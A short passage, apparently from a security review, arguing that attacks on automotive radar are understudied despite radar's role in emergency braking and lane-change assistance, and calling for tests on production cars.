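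The small number of radar studies does not show that radar is safe. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that radar supports automatic emergency braking, blind-spot detection and lane-change assistance, so a false reading could affect cars with little other automation. Chi and colleagues rate radio attacks as feasible, hard to notice and easy to switch on; high cost is the only disadvantage among their four criteria. A cost of more than 1,000 dollars may deter a vandal but is a small obstacle for someone determined to harm a particular person. Testing whether a current production car notices interference with its radar would clarify the risk more than another adversarial patch for a public detector.
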